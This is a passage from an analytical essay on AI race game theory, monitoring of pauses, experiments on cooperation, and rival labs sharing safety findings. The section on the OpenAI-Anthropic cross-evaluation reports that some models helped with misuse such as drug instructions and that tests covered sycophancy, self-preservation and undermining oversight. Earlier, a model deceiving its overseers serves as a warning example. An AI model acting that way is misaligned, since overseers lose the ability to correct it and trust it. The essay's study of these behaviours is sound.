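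Participation also sets an upper bound on m. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a country will join only if the agreement still leaves it at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two bounds meet at a window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed for deterrence would leave each country with less than it would get from racing.

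Deterring a country from cheating is easier than stopping it. With m at 0.032 and a 12-month window, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By the same formula, reducing that to 10% would require an m of 0.19 and lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating. This kind of agreement therefore relies on governments weighing the odds as they do in Gan's model.

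### Why the window shrinks

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later has the same initial capability but more computing power, so it catches up with the leader sooner. An observer watching only the capability gap would see no change.

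| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this example, the window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that voluntary cooperation can't hold. By month 24, the countries could still deter cheating, but paying for it would leave each worse off than racing. Before month 18.9, mutual compliance is an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, so month 18.9 is the latest the agreement could hold, not a forecast of how long it would last.

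A fixed detection standard fails for the same reason. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow at month 12, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up. The parties would have to tighten the standard as the pause went on, or schedule an earlier restart.

### Why similar rivals have less time

A follower that relies on diffusion slows down as it approaches the leader, which gives the leader extra time, but a follower with more computing power relies on its own research and doesn't slow down. If a follower six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country will pay for in Gan's example, so the agreement can't start. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries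 need a window of only 3.45 months, so the agreement can start.

When countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so the others have time to respond only if a small lead isn't decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can't begin if six months' worth is enough.

*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological supremacy is very valuable, the two countries can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

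### Safety research as part of the agreement

Gan also considers an agreement under which both countries do the same safety research and inspectors check that they do. In his simulation, this cuts the probability of catastrophe after a 36-month joint pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game, where the assumed risk under cooperation is 10%, raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Cooperation can then last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

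This works because the extra safety depends on compliance. Suppose instead that a safety discovery cut the risk by the same proportion whether the countries cooperated, cheated or raced. Gan's formulas then give payoffs of about 2.6 for cooperating, 3.5 for cheating and 1.4 for racing. The countries would need a window of 12.6 months, longer than the 12 they have at the start, so the agreement could never begin. The discovery might still make the world safer, but it would make the pause harder to agree on. Risk compensation has a similar effect on a single developer.

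The value of passing on safety knowledge also depends on how fast the leader is moving. Gan estimates how much the probability of catastrophe falls if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress and both programmes run to completion. When both countries race at full speed, adoption lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. When the leader limits capability research to 7.7% of its computing power and uses 25% for safety, adoption lowers it from 90% to 35%.

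### How much depends on the assumptions

The shrinking window is a fairly robust result. The window shrinks whenever computing power keeps growing while capability stays constant. Doubling the length of the full-speed race moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1, but other assumptions move it much further.

| Change to Gan's example | When cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | Until month 18.9 |
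| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | Until month 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The game uses the catastrophe risks from the simulation | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

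With monitoring at half cost, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. Beyond that limit, the leader's scheduled restart at month 36 comes before a cheating developer could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

The payoffs are the weakest part of the model. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The game also sets the risk of catastrophe in a race at 40%, while his simulation gives 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than rejoin the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower until safety research has made a race more survivable. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

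Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. Yet in his simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final capability level first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage. His dates apply if even a temporary lead is worth having, perhaps because a country could use it before the other caught up.

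In the model, countries can buy more detection, and every finding is true and public. In practice, inspectors may be unable to reach a hidden site, however much the countries spend. In Gan's example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a secret programme is somewhere inspectors can't go. To keep the overall chance of detection at 32%, they would need a 64% chance of finding it in the places they can visit. That would cost each country about 2.3, more than the 1.5 it gains. A cheating country would also choose its site to avoid inspectors, which makes the problem worse. A false alarm could also restart the race between two countries that had both complied.

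The monitoring cost also excludes any harm to a country's security from letting a rival inspect it, though that harm has made arms control agreements difficult. If each country considered the loss of secrecy as bad as the loss of the money it spent on monitoring, the effect would be the same as doubling the monitoring cost, and the agreement would never start.

A third country would probably make a monitoring agreement harder to achieve. The monitoring has to deter the country most tempted to cheat and be worth its price to the country that gains least, so adding a member doesn't make either condition easier to meet unless the new member helps to pay or changes the others' payoffs. A country that stays outside the agreement can race. Similarly, in Gan's model of competing labs, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the number of labs doesn't itself change the industry's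 total danger at a given research share.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

A monitor can also show that a rival has kept its word. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance until they choose to stop permanently. Only development creates risk, not use, so once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

The most important case is one in which racing is so dangerous that each firm wants to stop if its rival does. If each firm can see the other's decision immediately, both stop, because the first to move knows the other will see it and follow. If the news takes time to arrive, the first firm to stop falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. The rival can't conclude from hearing nothing that the other firm is still racing, because the news may not have arrived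 yet.

In a numerical example, a race leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units to arrive on average, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race forever and another in which both stop. If the news arrives faster, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. This requirement is lenient, but meeting it is enough only if each firm is certain that its rival is rational.

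Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. A firm's trust is the probability it gives to the rival's being rational. If news takes two units of time on average, their formulas give three ranges:

- *Trust below about 9%.* Both firms always race until disaster.
- *Trust from 9% to 17%.* Rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Neither will stop first.
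- *Trust above 17%.* Stopping first can pay, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as trust rises. At 50% trust, the chance is at most about 4%.

The thresholds are low because racing is so deadly in the example that even a small chance that the rival will follow is worth taking. The lowest range still describes an attitude like the one the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

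Faster monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. For two firms whose trust is about 8%, both stopping immediately is a possible outcome if news takes longer than 2.3 units of time on average, but they always race if it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units. When news arrives quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Once the delay falls below 0.56 units, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to justify the risk.

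In this example, the reversal affects only firms with trust between about 7% and 12%. Below about 5%, no speed of monitoring prevents the race. In practice, monitoring should perhaps come with an agreed stopping date, since a common date makes a joint stop possible when neither side will go first.

Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on stopping being permanent. In Gan's agreement, by contrast, the ability to restart deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of doing so might support an earlier stop, but might also sustain a race beyond the point at which both would otherwise have given up.

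### Learning how strong a rival is

Inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping an agreement may also learn how capable the rival's AI is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between states to deploy a dangerous military technology, in which each state trades off the technology's safety against its own performance. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they compare races in which rivals know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

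Revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, and harder if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a leader takes more risk when it knows the runner-up is close behind. Whether publishing capabilities helps therefore depends partly on what those capabilities are. Developers with nearly equal capabilities are the most likely to react by taking more risk, and in Gan's model they also have the least time to respond to cheating. They have a reason to agree on restraint before they open their laboratories to each other.

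### Warnings that rivals do not believe

A developer may hold evidence of danger that its rivals could use, such as a test in which its model deceived its overseers. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

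The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system stays in its current state even after conditions have changed. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk threshold for action so high that a warning cannot reach it. Even compelling evidence then fails to produce joint action.

The following example, whose numbers are not from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a lab would lose 10 in a disaster and 1 by running a safety project that prevents it. If the rival runs the same project, the lab should act once the risk exceeds 10%. If the rival doesn't, and the lab loses another 3 by falling behind, it should act only above 40%. Evidence may convince both labs that the risk is 30%, yet neither acts because each is waiting for the other.

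An actual accident might not end the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to AGI, predicts that a limited disaster will have little effect unless it changes what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. The disaster could even speed up the race if each developer rates its own chances above its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh add that if AI systems remain dangerous after development stops, evidence that the existing danger is high can prolong a race, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

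The early-warning paper's second result concerns labs that disclose selectively to make a danger look worse. A lab gains if a warning slows its rival, so the rival has reason to suspect exaggeration. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a type of model is dangerous. Each safety test raises an alarm for half of dangerous models and a tenth of safe ones, and the tests are independent. If the two labs chose one test in advance and it raises an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 56%. If the rival knows that the other lab ran ten tests and would show it only one that raised an alarm, seeing such a test should raise its estimate to 28%, because most safe models would set off at least one alarm in ten tests.

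With the full results, five alarms in ten would put the probability of danger at about 98%, while one in ten would put it below 1%. A lab that hides its reassuring results therefore cannot convince anyone when the danger is real. Promising to be honest may not help, since a lab that was exaggerating would make the same promise.

The paper concludes that a warning can be as credible as possible only if the rival can come close to verifying the evidence for itself. If that requires a comparable model, warnings will be most credible between labs of similar capability, which also have the least time to respond to each other's secret advances. A lab further behind would need access to the tests, the complete results and perhaps the model itself. Such access is hard to give without revealing how the model works.

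As a compromise, a third party could check what the rival can't see. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely while reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Such a body could confirm that a lab had disclosed all its tests without passing the details to the rival. The rival would then have to trust the body instead of the lab, which may be easier if the body gains nothing from slowing either lab.

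Labs may also suppress warnings rather than exaggerate them, because disclosing a danger before they have a remedy may expose them to lawsuits or damage their reputation. Workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect developers that report early. These rules would give labs less reason to stay silent, but rivals would still need a way to check the reports.

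## Controlled experiments on rivalry, monitoring and audits

The models are based on the assumption that developers work out what is best for them and then do it. Experiments can test that assumption on people. If researchers randomly assign participants to two versions of a situation that differ in one respect, they can attribute a difference in behaviour to that respect. The record of the AI companies doesn't allow this, because nobody can run the same race both with and without a monitor. But most of the relevant experiments are less realistic, with volunteers playing for small sums, though one changed how auditors inspected real factories.

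### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

The closest laboratory counterpart to an AI race builds on a game from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020). Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. Safe development costs something at every step, while unsafe development is free and s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they split it if they tie. But if the winner has ignored safety throughout, a disaster wipes out all its earnings with probability p.

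Suppose each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe developers get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they get it s times as fast and only with probability 1 − p, so their expected payoff per unit of time is s(1 − p) times as large. If p is above 1 − 1/s, both developers are therefore better off when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

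A developer that is unsure of its rival needs a higher risk, p, to choose safety. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so if the rival is equally likely to be either, a safe developer gets an average of 1/4 of the prize and an unsafe one gets 3s(1 − p)/4. Safety is therefore the better choice only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), this threshold is 78%, whereas both developers would gain from both being safe once p is above 33%. Between the two thresholds the developers face a dilemma, because both would gain if both were safe, but unsafe development takes over when players in the model copy whoever is doing better.

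*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a version of this game in pairs. Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. They played as companies seeking "technological supremacy", and the instructions for the race did not mention AI. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

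A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser kept what it had earned in the rounds.

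The researchers' formulas give these average payoffs for players who never change their choice:

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, there is no real dilemma, since two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60%, the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe and the best reply to an unsafe rival is to be unsafe, so the choice depends on how much a player trusts its rival. A player should be safe only if it thinks the chance of a safe rival is above about 68%. At 90%, this threshold falls to about 3%. By this calculation, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have made people behave much more safely.

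It made no difference. After the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, so it is the most reliable result in the study. In the 10% group, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But the researchers added that group after seeing how people had behaved in the first two, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the others. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

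The higher risk may have deterred so few people partly because players could mix their choices. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe ever after beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that single move carries a 10% chance of a setback and raises the prize from 50 points to 100. One Unsafe choice was therefore worth the risk in every group, although that can hardly explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time.

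### What the players responded to

Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who took riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race. If that carries over to AI, appointing more cautious executives would reduce unsafe choices less than one might hope.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. The spillover ran in both directions, since a safe move by one player was also followed by safer play from the other.

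The researchers looked for this pattern only after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they warn against treating it as cause and effect. Its size also depends on the statistical model. When they allowed each pair its own general level of unsafe play, as they had registered in advance, the odds of an unsafe move were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the most similar model without that allowance, the odds were 1.9 times as high. Some of what looks like a reply to the last move may therefore be a habit the pair had already formed. But the players in each pair were strangers matched at random, so if they ended up alike, they most likely influenced each other at some point in the race.

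The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A player's position in the race has a statistically significant effect in only one of the four main models that include it, and only barely (p = 0.048). In that model, a player one full step ahead has about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe if both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player chose Unsafe and the opponent chose Safe, the estimate reverses, and players who are ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position is also hard to separate from habit in this game, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

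To interpret the results, the researchers compared four simple strategies. Two play the same move every round, either Safe or Unsafe. The other two open with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's previous move. In a simulated population where successful strategies spread quickly, the always-unsafe strategy dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, copying after an unsafe start dominates at 60%, and copying after a safe start dominates at 90%. The always-safe strategy is never an equilibrium because it leaves a player open to the half-step trick.

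However, the simulation matches the experimental data best when success hardly affects which strategies spread, so behaviour is close to random. The researchers also fitted it to the typical level of unsafe play in each group rather than to individual players, so it can't show how many people used each strategy.

In the game, only the winner can suffer a setback, which limits how well the game represents AI development. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best reply to an unsafe rival is to deliberately lose by half a step, which earns about 17 points instead of 7. An AI developer can't escape a shared hazard by coming second. The stakes were also tiny, and each "company" was one person deciding within two minutes, with no safety staff to object and no investors to satisfy.

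No participant faced more than one rival. In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, unsafe development became much less common when a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. Arranging the players on a regular grid, where each had the same number of rivals, made almost no difference. Results from pairs may therefore not apply to an industry with a few dominant companies.

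### When rivals expect to meet again

The race experiment lets players respond to each other several times, but it doesn't vary how long they expect to keep interacting. Economists have studied the effect of that expectation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, as in the earlier example of two developers without verification, a player does better by defecting (racing) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The game continues after each round with a fixed probability, so players don't know which round will be the last.

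Theory gives two thresholds for that probability. Let g be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and l what it loses by cooperating with a defector, both divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Cooperation can last if the probability of another round is at least g/(1 + g), because each player can threaten to defect forever after a breach. This assumes that the other player will start by cooperating. If the other player may instead defect from the beginning, and is equally likely to do either, the probability must be at least (g + l)/(1 + g + l) for cooperation to be the better choice.

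In the two-developer example, a developer gains 1 by racing alone and loses 2 by showing restraint alone, and mutual restraint is worth 2 more than mutual racing. Dividing the first two amounts by the third gives g = 0.5 and l = 1. The developers can sustain restraint if the chance of another round is at least one-third, but a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint should try restraint only if that chance is at least 60%. Between those two thresholds, a pact could work, but neither developer has much reason to take the risk.

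*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 studies. Participants usually played many complete games, each with a new partner. In the first round of their seventh game, 49% cooperated if the lower threshold was met, compared with 14% if it was not. For the higher threshold, the figures were 56% and 16%. Cooperation is therefore much more common where it is possible in theory, but even then people often fail to cooperate. In one study where cooperation was possible in theory, a person who cooperated alone stood to lose eight times what they would gain from mutual cooperation, and cooperation was very low. Askell and colleagues' "low exposure", which means losing less by cooperating alone, seems to matter as much as their argument implies.

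Experience also changes the picture. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round if g and l were both 0.5:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

The prospect of a long relationship raises cooperation by only 13 percentage points in the first game, but by 61 in the fifteenth. People have to learn that cooperation benefits them when the future is long, and they learn it by playing whole games to the end and starting again. AI developers may have only one race, which would put them in the position of first-game players. They have dealt with rivals in other settings, and they employ people who can work out when cooperation would benefit them. But the experiments give no reason to assume that developers will restrain themselves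 simply because restraint is possible in theory and would benefit them all.

### Seeing a rival's moves through noise

In the studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, every player could see exactly what the other had done. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) varied this in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In their experiment, 206 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round, under one of three kinds of monitoring. Some saw the other player's actual move. Others saw a signal of it that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players could see both signals. The rest saw equally noisy signals in private, so neither player knew what the other had seen. Average earnings for each combination of moves were the same in all three groups, so any difference between them came from the monitoring.

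| Cooperation rate | Accurate | Noisy and shared | Noisy and private |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| All rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| After cooperating and seeing an apparent defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |

The first two rows cover the last four games, when people had some experience. In theory, private monitoring should make cooperation very hard, yet people cooperated as often with it as with accurate monitoring. They cooperated most with shared signals, although not all the differences are statistically reliable. Cooperation was higher with shared signals than with accurate monitoring over all rounds, and higher than with private signals in the first round.

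Players coped with the noise by being slower to retaliate. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about a third of players under accurate monitoring, and about half under either kind of noisy monitoring, used strategies that did not retaliate after a single bad signal. Waiting makes sense when a rival is fairly trustworthy. If signals are wrong 10% of the time and a player thinks its rival is 90% likely to be cooperating, one bad signal lowers that probability to 50%. If the player started at 60%, the same signal lowers it to 14%. The less two developers trust each other, the more likely a false alarm is to end their cooperation.

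In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing. With errors like these, that threat would be ruinous. Even if both players always cooperated, there would be a 19% chance in every round that at least one signal was wrong. By Aoyagi and colleagues' formula, players who punish forever after the first bad signal get only 37% of the gains from lasting cooperation. More patient players give a cheat at least one free move. This does little harm in a laboratory game with many rounds to come, but in Gan's model of a pause between two countries, waiting for a second alarm could use up the whole response window.

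Every group in the experiment had some monitoring, so the results can't show how much players would cooperate without any. Other studies that Aoyagi and colleagues review suggest that the quality of the information does matter once errors become common. Matsushima and Toyama found more cooperation when signals were right 90% of the time than when they were right 60% of the time. Duffy and Ochs gave players a new partner from a small group in every round and found that cooperation did not last, although in theory it could have. Players could see what each partner did but couldn't hold the same partner to account later.

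Aoyagi and colleagues also point to evidence from real rivals. Companies that illegally fixed the prices of citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share their sales figures. Although they had a strong interest in cooperating and plenty of experience in their industries, they didn't rely on private impressions of whether the others were cheating.

### Punishing the cheat and not the group

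A player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can punish a defector only by defecting too. With more than two players, this also hurts everyone who has cooperated. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested what happens when people can punish specific individuals. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens. If one kept everything while the others gave everything, that member ended up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

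Without punishment, contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds. In other rounds, members could see what each had given and pay to reduce another's earnings. They mostly punished people who had given less than the rest, and in groups that stayed together, contributions rose close to the maximum. Much of this increase came from the threat of punishment, since a member who expects a fine for giving too little has a reason to give more.

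Later research showed that punishment can fail to increase cooperation. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran similar games in 16 cities. In some of them, participants often punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, perhaps in revenge for earlier fines. Where this was common, the power to punish did little to raise contributions. AI companies that could penalize one another would face the same risk, especially if they disagreed about what counted as a breach or resented a competitor that set a stricter standard.

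### Who pays the auditor

The players in these games got their information from an experimenter with no reason to lie, whereas real companies often rely on auditors who do have a reason. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, each factory hires and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports illegal pollution may lose the client, while a reputation for leniency attracts other clients.

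Before the experiment, the regulator, the factories and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was usually less than the cost of taking the measurements, and some auditors had probably not taken them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They assigned about half at random to a new system with four changes:

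- *Assignment.* The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, so the factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
- *Payment.* A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the audit found.
- *Back-checks.* Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

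Under the normal system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system reduced the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

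The researchers also measured pollution at factories under both systems about six months after the last audits. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest factories had made most of the cuts. This matters more for safety than the reports do, because an honest audit can still leave a company as dangerous as before.

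Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or what effect changing only who paid would have had. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If auditors got a higher fee but nobody checked their work, factories could still bribe them. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to invent the readings.

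Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain why auditors reported more honestly. The average fee rose by 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who began taking proper measurements would spend about 26,000 more. The typical auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent the results. The most likely reasons for the change are the chance that a back-check would expose false reports and the loss of any reward for pleasing the factory.

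An AI developer that selects and pays its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest, which random assignment and payment from a common fund could remove. The back-checks would be harder to copy because they relied on a legal limit for pollution and a standard way to measure it. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and show that the first reading was wrong. Where there is no agreed test for a danger from AI systems, two honest evaluators may reach different conclusions, and paying them to agree could make their reports more alike without making them more accurate.

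The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about one in ten of the factories, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. That probably explains why the dirtiest factories cut their emissions most. Two AI developers that exchanged equally honest audits without a regulator would have to punish violations themselves, by speeding up or ending the agreement.

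## What rival AI companies have shared

AI companies have given their competitors test results, security warnings and accounts of their own accidents. It is much harder to find out whether a competitor used any of this or its systems became safer. Duflo and colleagues could measure factory emissions months after an honest audit, but there is no equally direct way to measure the effect of a safety finding shared between AI companies. Usually the sender describes what it shared, but the receiver does not report how it used the information. DeepSeek is an exception because it reported its use of constitutional AI.

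### Testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results simultaneously on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already available to the public.

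Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other more access to their models than a customer gets. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that the tests ran with some external safeguards switched off. These safeguards are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests and answers. Switching them off lets testers see how the model itself behaves, but giving a competitor a version with fewer protections takes some trust.

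Anthropic tested whether the models flattered users, reported wrongdoing on their own initiative, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm. It also measured how well they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested, among other things, how often Claude invented facts and how well it withstood attempts to override its instructions.

None of the models that Anthropic and OpenAI tested seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. In OpenAI's tests of whether models invent facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

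That last figure shows how hard it can be to turn a competitor's test into an improvement. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 35 wrong. The first model makes far fewer errors per question (10% versus 35%), but only slightly fewer per answer (33% versus 39%). How much safer the first model looks depends on which measure the tester uses, and two companies can reasonably disagree about which to use.

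The exercise avoided one problem with the early-warning model, in which a lab shows its rival only the alarming results. Anthropic published a favourable finding about o3 alongside unfavourable ones about other OpenAI models, which makes its criticisms more believable.

It is less clear that either company's models became safer. In its report on the exercise, OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it launched after the tests, had improved substantially in areas like sycophancy (excessive flattery) and hallucination (invented facts). But OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the tests, because in April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. It would probably have worked on the problem without Anthropic's help, so the improvement in GPT-5 is weak evidence of a spillover. Stronger evidence would be a flaw that only the competitor had found, followed by a fix and a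 repeat of the same test.

Both companies were cautious about what the tests could establish. eWeek reports that they looked for undesirable tendencies and did not try to model a full threat. Anthropic's team called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature". Cooperation on access may also have been fragile, since according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly afterwards in a dispute over the terms of use.

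A company can also test a competitor's released models without permission. In October 2025, Anthropic published Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI system to probe another for bad behaviour, and used it on 14 models from several developers. This kind of testing requires very little trust, but it covers only the models the competitor sells, with their external safeguards on. Testing unreleased models requires permission. Those models matter more for pacing, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis gain from cheating only while their progress stays hidden.

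### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that began work in July 2023, has the most formal arrangement for sharing. Meserole (2026), its executive director, named six member companies in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope.

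The agreement covers three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* set out:

- *Vulnerabilities.* These are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in its training data.
- *Threats.* These are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible, how they attack and what traces they leave.
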